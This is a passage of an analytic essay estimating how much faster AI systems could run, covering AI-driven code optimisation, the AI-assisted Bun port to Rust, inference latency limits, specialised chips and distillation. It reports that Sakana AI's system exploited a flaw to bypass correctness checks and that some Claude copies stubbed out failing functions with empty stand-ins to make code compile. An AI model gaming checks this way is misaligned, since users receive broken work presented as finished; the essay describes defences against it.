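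Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, one such system, in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google applied it to code that experts had already tuned. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for a language model's attention step up to 32.5% faster, and it found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

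At Google's scale, 0.7% is worth a lot of money. As a factor in a speed forecast, though, it is 1.007.

The factor of 52 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

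If the version that runs 52 times faster does the same arithmetic on the same machine, the utilisation formula implies that the original used no more than 1/52 of the machine's capacity, or about 2%. A training run that already uses 40% of its machine's capacity couldn't speed up that much. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that readers should not take it as a speedup of real training.

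The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task. Their average speedup rose about 17-fold in under a year, which is strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at finding waste, though the test is Anthropic's own and the company sells the models that do well on it. The human comparison gives the time a researcher needs to reach a 4-fold speedup, but not how large a speedup a good one would reach in a month, so we can't tell whether 52-fold is beyond human engineers or just beyond what they would do in a day.

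Public benchmarks differ in their starting code too. KernelBench, from Stanford researchers, has 250 tasks that start with operations written in PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for AI models. A model must write a correct kernel that runs faster than PyTorch's version, which often already calls tuned routines. GSO uses real software projects and compares an agent's improvement with an expert developer's improvement to the same code. When GSO came out in 2025, leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of its 102 tasks, but there have been several generations of models since then.

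AscendGYM, a newer benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, covers kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Clark writes in *Import AI 482* that the agent starts with a correct kernel and has to make it faster within an acceptable budget. The benchmark measures how well one improvement works across many uses, the best speed for particular input sizes, and the cost of getting there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the ranking but not the speedups, so his account doesn't show how much faster the models made the kernels.

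I expect larger gains on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's, because fewer people have tuned software for them, and for fewer years. The same would apply to any new chip. Hardware that looks weak at first may therefore get much faster after it is installed, and agents that can write kernels would bring those gains sooner.

### Catching fast code that is wrong

Skipping some of a program's work is the easiest way to make it faster, so a system rewarded only for speed may do that before it finds a real improvement. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels were not faster. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

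The usual defence is to run the old and new programs on random inputs and compare the results. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, so the test has to allow small differences, and the new program can exploit that allowance. It can also pass while working only for the input sizes in the test. Checking with new inputs and other sizes catches some of these problems. It also helps to keep the timing and checking code where the program can't alter it or read the expected answers.

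The hardware's peak speed provides another check, which takes almost no effort. If a kernel seems to do more operations per second than the chip can, it has skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong. An operation that already ran at 10% of peak can do the same work at most 10 times faster, so a claimed speedup of 100 must be wrong.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Rewriting a large program used to be so expensive that companies often put up with wasteful code. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days and used about $165,000 worth of AI at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line. Sumner thinks three engineers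 who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. The estimate for human engineers is his own guess. But Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found that version's number in his own installation.

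Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changed code and none of the first copy's reasoning. The first complete draft didn't work at all, and the compiler found about 16,000 errors in it.

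At that stage the copies were told to get the code to compile, and some took the shortcut of replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Bun's existing tests did most of the checking. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version, and on Linux they made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The team still later found 19 things that the translation had broken. In one case, a line of Zig both did some work and checked the result. The nearly identical line in Rust is left out of the version that users get, so that version skipped the work, while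 the version that developers test still did it.

A program without such tests would have been far harder to translate safely. The equivalent for an AI model would be a thorough test of whether it still behaves as before, which is harder to write than a test of whether a file opens correctly.

The effect on speed was small. Sumner measured gains of 2 to 5% in web requests handled per second and in the speed of common programming jobs. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, in 464 milliseconds instead of 517. Part of the gain came from a compiler feature that can optimise across the boundary between Bun's Rust code and its C++ code, which makes up about a fifth of Bun.

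Zig was already a fast language that compiles to machine code, and the team deliberately kept Bun's design the same. The rewrite was meant to prevent crashes and memory leaks, and it did much better at that. After building the same project 2,000 times in one process, the old version held 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6. A saving like that can make room for more copies on a machine that runs out of memory before processor time. But the saving came from fixing a leak that accumulated over many builds, so programs that run briefly would gain much less.

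The Bun port changes the reading-group argument's assumptions about the cost and timing of a rewrite more than its estimate of the speedup. If a rewrite takes 11 days instead of a year, a new AI program's owners could get the available speedup within weeks of getting the program to work. They could also have agents clean up each prototype during development, which strengthens the objection that little of the 1,000-fold speedup would remain by the time a program reached human level.

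### The factor for a forecast

A prototype built on a spare machine is the most likely kind of program to have very inefficient code. If its builders wrote it in plain Python and never profiled it, a rewrite could plausibly make it 100 times faster, and possibly 1,000 times. Speedups that large would require the prototype to do its heavy computation without the standard numerical libraries, which would be a strange choice for anyone building an AI system now.

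For an AI model that already runs on tuned routines, a forecaster can assume that better code would make it 1 to 2 times as fast, with a maximum of 2.5 times at 40% utilisation. If a single user got the whole gain as serial speed, a factor of 2 would shorten the ten-hour task to seven hours, and a factor of 2.5 would shorten it to 6.4. The gain of 3 to 5 times for tests and tools comes from the record of internet services and already includes better code, so multiplying it by another factor for rewriting would count that improvement twice.

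## How fast one AI model can run on many machines or on special chips

Once engineers have tuned a model's code, generating text faster requires more chips or different ones. Adding chips speeds up a single user's answer less than one might expect, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time.

An installation makes one pass through the whole model to produce each token. A large model has around a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies its input by several matrices of weights and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The next pass normally can't begin until this one ends, because its input includes the new token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes, one after another.

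A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes a response, because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start and one pass can process thousands of them together.

### Why adding chips stops helping

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, worked out how fast this process can go. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, divides the time for one pass into four parts, which Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same work, explains in plain words:

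- arithmetic, the time the chips take to multiply and add
- memory reading, the time the weights take to travel from memory to the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic
- network transfer, the amount of data that chips send each other divided by the speed of the links
- fixed latency, the time it takes to start a routine or an exchange between chips, however little data it involves

A single chip generating text spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. An H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip, reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read 70 billion weights of one byte each. It must read them all for each token, which limits it to 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

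With two chips, each can hold half the weights, and reading them takes half as long. But each chip has only part of every layer's result, and the chips must combine their parts before the next layer can start. Epoch AI puts the fixed latency of one such exchange at 30 microseconds on a standard machine with eight H100s using a common protocol, even if the chips exchange only a single byte.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs two exchanges per layer. The exchanges take

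100 × 2 × 30 microseconds = 6 milliseconds

per token. At 6 milliseconds per token, the model can't write more than 167 tokens per second, however many chips the owner adds. If its weights take up 200 gigabytes (an invented figure), the speeds work out as follows:

| H100 chips | Reading the weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 7.6 ms | 6 ms | 74 |
| 80 | 0.76 ms | 6 ms | 148 |
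| 800 | 0.08 ms | 6 ms | 165 |

The first tenfold increase in chips doubles the speed, and the next adds only 11%.

Faster software raises this ceiling. In Erdil's paper, the protocol has a fixed latency of 6.8 microseconds, but each layer takes four exchanges, because a large installation needs one after each matrix multiplication. For 100 layers, that comes to 2.7 milliseconds per token, or 368 tokens per second. Starting each multiplication takes about 4 microseconds more, which lowers the ceiling to about 230. Designers can also raise the ceiling by running two parts of each layer side by side, as in Google's PaLM. This can cut the exchanges from four to two, but they have to choose this arrangement before they train the model.

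The table also flatters large installations, since it keeps the exchange time constant. In reality an exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil gives a simplified formula for this. Let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and let E be the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time data takes to travel from one chip to the next. With N chips, the time per token is about

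2E(√N − 1) + R/N

The square root appears because engineers cut each matrix along both its rows and its columns, so only about √N chips take part in any one exchange. More chips shrink the second term and enlarge the first, and the total is smallest when N = (R/E)^(2/3). For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, R is about 42 milliseconds at two bytes per weight and E is about 0.32 milliseconds. The best number of chips is then 26, which gives 234 tokens per second, and adding more chips slows the output.

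The reading-group commenter's second factor of 1,000, from buying more machines, therefore adds nothing to serial speed if the first owner already used the best number of chips.

At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly

3 × E^(2/3) × R^(1/3)

Erdil derives two rules of thumb from this. Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth only doubles the speed. Speed falls with the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times as large runs about a tenth as fast. (R grows in proportion to size, and E grows with the number of layers, which tends to follow the fourth root of size. The exponents then add up to a half.) Faster exchanges help more than faster memory, since making exchanges eight times as fast would quadruple the speed.

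These rules fit the published measurements well, given how simple they are. Google's best times for three sizes of PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many blocks of weights for each token, so they can be faster than their total size suggests.

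Erdil also compared three generations of Nvidia chips running Llama 3 70B. With a fuller version of his model, he found a maximum of 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The maximum speed for one user was therefore about 1.45 times as high on the H100 as on the V100, two generations earlier.

### What speed for one user costs in total output

Operators serve users in batches because, as Dean explained, each reading of the weights can then serve many of them at once. Erdil's model gives the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as the reading:

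bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

In the simplest case, an H100 running a model with two-byte weights can serve up to about 300 users at once without slowing any of them down.

In practice, users slow each other down. The model keeps a record of each user's text so far, the KV cache, and has to reread it for every new token. Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. Davies, Crago and colleagues calculate in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) that for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights, one user with a text of 64,000 tokens needs nearly 16 gigabytes of cache. The weights take about 377 gigabytes. The installation therefore reads 393 gigabytes per pass for one such user and 881 for 32. If speed depended only on how much data is read, each of the 32 would get a little under half the speed of a single user, and the installation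 would write about 14 times as many tokens in total. The data that chips send each other also grows with the number of users.

Davies and three colleagues, all at Nvidia when they wrote the paper, built a model called LIMINAL to estimate how fast different kinds of hardware could serve a language model. For Llama 3.1 405B running on 128 chips with a short text, they estimate a top speed of 776 tokens per second for a single user. The same chips could generate 337,000 tokens per second in total if each user accepted 28 tokens per second. Serving one user at top speed is therefore 28 times faster for that user but reduces total output by a factor of about 430.

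An operator can avoid most of that loss by running slightly below top speed. For Llama 3 70B, Davies and colleagues find that lowering the speed by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The gain is much smaller for long texts, because the separate caches then make up more of the data read.

Companies have begun to charge more for faster service. OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol runs about 2.5 times as fast as the standard service at twice the price, according to Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. Anthropic had earlier added a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6. Machine Brief's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex-Spark Blazes on Cerebras Chips* gives its speed as 2.5 times the standard 68.2 tokens per second, or about 170.

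Customers seem willing to pay for speed. To reproduce the speeds providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, which makes a token delivered twice as fast worth about eight times as much. Erdil inferred this from what providers offered, without asking customers.

### Writing several tokens per pass

One way around the limit is to get more than one token from each pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can check them together because they already exist, like the tokens of a prompt.

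The large model calculates its own probability for each drafted token. If that probability is at least as high as the small model's, the software keeps the token. Otherwise, the software keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected set of probabilities. These rules give the text exactly the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone, so speculative decoding speeds up a program without changing its behavior.

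If the software keeps each token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, a pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a)

tokens. Erdil measured values of a between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of models in the Llama family. With a = 0.8 and k = 5, the yield is about 3.4 tokens. If the small model needs a tenth as long per token as the large one (an invented figure), drafting adds half a pass, and the gain is 3.4/1.5, or a little over twofold. Longer drafts soon stop helping. Even an endless draft from a small model that took no time at all would yield only 1/(1 − a) tokens per pass, which is 5 at a = 0.8.

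Erdil's model predicts that, at the same cost per token, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 1.66 times as fast and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. Providers already use speculative decoding widely, so a new forecast shouldn't add this gain to speeds measured today.

Another approach is to train a model that writes many tokens at once. A diffusion language model, for example, starts with a block of placeholders and improves the whole block in a series of passes. If it completes 200 tokens in 20 passes, it needs a tenth as many passes as an ordinary model. But the model picks each token independently of the others it picks in the same pass, so using fewer passes tends to reduce accuracy. The owner also has to train a new model, which may behave differently from the old one.

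### Wafer-sized chips

Chip makers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. The company Cerebras makes one chip from nearly the whole wafer. The chip has 44 gigabytes of memory right beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the weights travel only a short way. Data also moves between parts of the wafer much faster than between separate chips, which shortens the exchanges.

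Large models still need several wafers. In May 2026, VentureBeat (2026) described how Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token. At half a byte each, the weights take about 500 gigabytes, and Cerebras spreads them over roughly 20 wafer systems. All the experts in a layer sit on the same wafer, so the heaviest data exchanges stay on that wafer. Each token passes through the wafers in turn, so different wafers can work on different users' tokens at the same time.

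The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured this service at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the best provider using GPUs (the kind of chip that Nvidia makes and most AI services run on) and 23 times as fast as the median provider. The wafer reads its own memory about 6,500 times as fast as an H100 does. The much smaller gain in output speed fits Erdil's account fairly well, since faster memory brings diminishing returns and a GPU provider can also spread the reading over many chips.

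OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. In August 2026 the company began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware to selected customers at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service. This implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The model is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the hardware and how OpenAI uses it. Some of the gain probably comes from smaller batches, because the standard service aims for low cost.

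Later that month Cerebras announced a new system, the CS-4. In a press release, Cerebras (2026) claims that it generates over 4,400 tokens per second for each user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and is up to twice as fast as the previous system. The company doubled the memory bandwidth and cut the latency of connections leaving the wafer from 5 microseconds to as little as 2. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* that the cloud company Gimlet plans to combine Cerebras wafers with GPUs, aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second, but doesn't name the model that would run at that speed.

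Nvidia has also bought technology from Groq, a maker of low-latency chips, in a deal that VentureBeat puts at $20 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the first Nvidia racks based on that technology are in production, so fast inference may become easier to buy. At the Kimi launch, Cerebras had too little capacity to offer the model to the public, and its product marketing director, James Wang, said that serving Kimi left no room for six other models.

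Wang told VentureBeat that Cerebras's prices are in the middle to upper range of GPU providers' prices, and that it doesn't compete for customers who are content with 20 tokens per second. OpenAI, which buys from both kinds of supplier, still considers GPUs the cheapest way to produce tokens for general use.

### Chips with the weights built in

The Toronto company Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights into the circuits of the chip. Its first product, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, a single transistor both stores four bits of the model and does the associated multiplication, so the chip never fetches weights from memory. A separate memory on the chip holds each user's text and small adjustments to the model.

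Taalas reports that its HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Cerebras reaches about 1,900 on the same model, so building the weights into the chip made it roughly nine times as fast. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a measured range of 14,357 to 16,960, depending on conditions, but these figures also come from Taalas. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the chip stores the weights with unusually low precision, a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. Such coarse rounding can change a model's answers, so the HC1 doesn't run quite the same program as the other chips.

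The HC1's speed would be hard to keep in a large model. The chip is already about as big as an ordinary chip can be, and a trillion weights at the same density would fill 125 such chips. They would have to exchange results, which would bring back the latency that Erdil describes. If the square-root rule held for such hardware, which nobody has shown, a dense model with 405 billion weights would run at about 2,400 tokens per second. Taalas planned to have second-generation chips ready for the largest models by winter 2026.

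An owner who wants to update the model needs a new chip. Taalas says it can go from a finished model to a working chip in two months, because only two of the chip's metal layers change. But its first chip, released in February 2026, held a model that was already 19 months old. In August the chip maker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) questions whether any model will stay in use long enough to justify its own chip. Hardwired chips seem best suited to a program that its owners consider finished, and the first intelligent program would probably be far from finished.

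| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Who gives the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | one Taalas chip | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116 billion, 5 billion per token | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | undisclosed | Cerebras wafers | over 1,000 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion, 32 billion per token | about 20 Cerebras systems | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
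| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | undisclosed | Cerebras wafers | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 170 | Machine Brief |

Only the figure for Kimi K2.6 comes from an independent tester. The fastest models in the table are small or use few of their weights for each token, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a leading model to run at the speed in the top row.

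### From token speed to finished work

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how much of this speed a user notices. It writes over 1,000 tokens per second, and Machine Brief puts its token speed at about 15 times its predecessor's. In OpenAI's demonstration, Spark built a simple snake game in 9 seconds, while the larger GPT-5.3-Codex took nearly 43, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second*. Spark was therefore only 4.8 times as fast on the whole task.

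OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) divides the duration of a task into writing the output, reading the input, running tools and network overhead. Only writing the output depends directly on tokens per second. The demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because Spark is a smaller model that makes minimal edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. The two models may well have written different amounts of text.

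Once the model was fast, delays that had hardly mattered before became noticeable, so OpenAI reduced them. It cut the overhead for each round trip between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80% and halved the wait for the first token. These changes also help its slower models.

GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better measurement, because the same model did the work at both speeds. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast mode completed GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. Cerebras ran the test itself. If generation ran the full 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that it took about 88% of the original time, so even instant generation would have made these tasks only 8.7 times as fast.

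A request that involves no tools benefits more fully from faster chips, because the model only has to read, reason and write. VentureBeat reports that Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras to answer a programming question with 10,000 tokens of input, and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service, 29 times as long.

### How much further speed could go

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen expects far more. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which Llama 70B, running on Cerebras hardware at about 1,500 tokens per second, finished a task in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if engineers could cut that to about 10 milliseconds, making it 150 times faster. He argues more broadly that nothing in physics limits a machine with human-level ability to the speed of human thought. A virtual-reality headset already draws a new frame every 10 milliseconds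 on cheap hardware.

He lists ten ways to reduce latency. Some change only the hardware, through higher clock speeds with better cooling, chips with the weights built in, or circuits that use light. Others change the model by pruning it, merging its layers or training it to reason in fewer words. He also suggests changing the task, for example by inventing a programming language compact enough for a model to write a whole program in a few tokens.

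Taalas has since tried one of Gwern's routes and gained a factor of about nine over Cerebras on a small model, partly by using less precise weights. Two more gains of that size would bring the total above his factor of 150. But he doesn't calculate what each route would contribute, and some overlap. For instance, once the weights are built into the circuits, a smaller model no longer saves time reading them from memory. He also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds, which matters because someone has to pay for the engineering.

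In *LIMINAL*, Davies and colleagues estimate the minimum time large models need to generate text one token at a time. They add up the time for memory, arithmetic and exchanges between chips, assuming nearly perfect software. The current version (2025) reports that these estimates differ from measurements on existing hardware by 7.6% on average. With near-future memory or wafer-sized chips, they estimate speeds of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for texts of 128,000 tokens. They conclude that exceeding 10,000 tokens per second will take new algorithms as well as better hardware.

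The exchanges are again the main reason. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and LIMINAL assumes three exchanges for each, or 378 per token. At 1.5 microseconds each, the study's figure for large groups of chips, the exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds per token. That limits the model to about 1,760 tokens per second even if its memory were infinitely fast. To write 10,000 tokens per second, the chips would have to complete each exchange in about a quarter of a microsecond, even if everything else took zero time.

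Light travels about 80 meters in a quarter of a microsecond, so physics doesn't rule this out, and to that extent Gwern is right. But ceilings of this kind also depend on engineering assumptions. Erdil's maximum for Llama 3.1 405B was 122 tokens per second with speculative decoding, while LIMINAL gives 776 without it. Much of the difference comes from the exchanges, which take several times as long with the standard Nvidia software that Erdil assumed. Estimates vary even within the LIMINAL project. The 2025 paper gives DeepSeek-V3 a ceiling of about 660 tokens per second on 128 chips, while *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides by the paper's co-author Sankaralingam, gives 2,400.

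Sankaralingam's slides are also more optimistic overall. They describe 5,000 tokens per second as easily achievable with established technology and 50,000 as requiring new algorithms. The 5,000 figure is for GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only 5 billion weights per token. For Kimi K2, a close relative of the Kimi model that Cerebras serves, the ceiling is 2,600.

Gwern and the LIMINAL researchers disagree less than you would think from their numbers. Most of his routes to higher speed would count as new algorithms or smaller models, which the researchers also consider necessary. Taalas's 17,000 tokens per second is consistent with their study too, because it lists smaller models as one way to exceed 10,000. The study does undermine the idea that an owner can make a large model another 100 times faster by moving it unchanged to better machines. For a speedup that large, the owner has to change the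 program and then check that the new one is still as capable.

### The ten-hour task at higher speeds

Suppose the agent in the ten-hour task starts on a standard service at 54 tokens per second. Moving to 750 tokens per second makes generation about 14 times faster, close to the factor of 15 worked out earlier, so the task again takes about 4.4 hours. Generation then takes 26 minutes, and raising the speed further to 10,000 tokens per second would save only 24 minutes.

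The agent gains more if its tools also get faster. If the three hours of tests and tools run 3 to 5 times faster, in line with what internet services have achieved, the task at 750 tokens per second takes 2 to 2.4 hours. That is four to five times faster than at the start, and the hour spent waiting for people is then the largest part of the task or close to it.

For a large model on a standard service, a forecaster can assume that special hardware multiplies serial speed by 10 to 15, since customers can already buy that speedup at a premium. LIMINAL's range for near-future hardware, 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, corresponds to a factor of about 30 to 50. A factor of 200, which would take the model just past 10,000 tokens per second, is a reasonable upper limit if the model itself is unchanged. These factors start from a service that already uses tuned code, and they include speculative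 decoding where the provider uses it, so multiplying them by the earlier factor of 1 to 2 for better code would count some gains twice. They don't apply to throughput, which usually falls when an operator uses the same chips to serve each user faster.

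## Replacing a large model with a smaller one or with ordinary code

The owner of a large model can have it teach a small model to give similar answers, or have it write ordinary code that does one of its jobs without a model, instead of moving it to better machines. Both are forms of distillation, which means replacing a large program with a smaller one that reproduces what it does. The small model can still attempt any task, though it will fail more often, while the code can only do the job it was written for, such as sorting invoices.

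### How a large model teaches a small one

In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues trained a compact model to imitate the predictions of a large group of models, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

A model that recognises handwritten digits gives each possible digit i a score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

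qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A good model shown a 2 might put the chance that it is a 3 at one in a million and the chance that it is a 7 at one in a billion. The difference shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but both probabilities are too small to affect the training of a student model. Raising T to 20 takes the twentieth root of the odds, so the 3 becomes half as likely as the 2, and the 7 about a third as likely. If these were the only three digits, the teacher's probabilities would be 54%, 27% and 19%.

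The student trains at the same temperature to minimise

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's. The sum is smallest when the two match. If the correct answers are known, a second term with a lower weight rewards the student for those too. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test. A network with about half as many weights made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained to match the large network's probabilities. They also removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted a single number, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

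They also replaced a group of ten speech-recognition models with one student of the same size as each member. The student kept more than 80% of the accuracy that the group had gained over a single model, and used a tenth of the computation. As with wasteful code, much of this tenfold saving comes from the inefficient starting point, since averaging ten nearly identical models takes ten times the computation of one and improves accuracy only slightly.

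### Learning from written reasoning

Developers can also train a small language model on text that a larger one writes. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how R1 wrote solutions to a large set of problems, a filter kept only the correct ones, and the small models learned to predict those solutions token by token. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in all, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

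The reasoning matters because it gives the student model the intermediate steps. *Position* (2026) argues that a student trained only on final answers may learn shortcuts that work on typical problems but fail on longer or slightly altered ones.

The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and four of its students solved on the first try.

| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
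| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion student keeps about nine tenths of the teacher's scores with a twentieth of the weights. It mostly saves memory, since it does only about 14% less arithmetic per token. The student uses all of its weights for every token, while R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) notes. The 7-billion student does about a fifth of the teacher's arithmetic but loses 24 points in mathematics. The smallest student does a twenty-fifth of the arithmetic, and its score isn't far above guessing on the science test, where each question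 has four options.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, by rewarding it for correct answers. It solved 47% of the AIME problems, while the student of the same size solved 72.6%. Small models therefore seem much better at copying a strategy than at discovering one. Someone has to build the large model first, but its owner can then produce reasonably good small ones almost immediately.

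### What the student loses

The scores above come from tests much like the problems that R1 solved for its students, and students do worse on unfamiliar work. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested a student with 8 billion weights on 44 tasks unlike its training data. The teacher completed 20, and the student completed 9 on one attempt and 11 on another, about half as many. This student had learned from only 37 examples of the teacher's work, so the result is probably close to a worst case.

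A success rate that low can cancel the gain in speed. Suppose a student generates tokens twice as fast as its teacher, which cuts the ten-hour task to seven hours, but succeeds only 51% of the time, while the teacher always succeeds. If somebody can recognise a failure and start again, the student needs an average of 7/0.51 hours, or nearly 14, to complete the task successfully, compared with the teacher's ten.

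Even this calculation is too favorable to the student, because it treats each attempt as independent. The 8-billion-parameter student completed 14 different tasks over its two attempts. Independent attempts with the same success rates would have completed about 18, so the student tended to fail on the same tasks both times.

A student model can also learn a skill too narrowly. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find a hidden rule by proposing examples, then tested it on a related puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. Its success rate on the second puzzle rose only from 32% to between 34% and 36%, depending on the teacher. The training did no harm elsewhere, since scores on school mathematics changed by at most 2%. *Probing to Refine* (2026) gives the simpler example of a distilled model that solves 5 − 2 = 3 but then fails on 3 + 2 = 5.

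Whether a student learns facts depends on how it is trained. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores it. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with chains of table lookups. The student followed every step in the right order but looked up the wrong numbers, writing 0135, for example, where the table had 8135. Presumably the teacher never rewarded the right number because the student never wrote it. A student trained on the teacher's text did learn the entries.

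Distillation can also damage abilities the student model already had. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterward. Some students now confidently made up facts. Others reached the right answer, then rechecked it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one.

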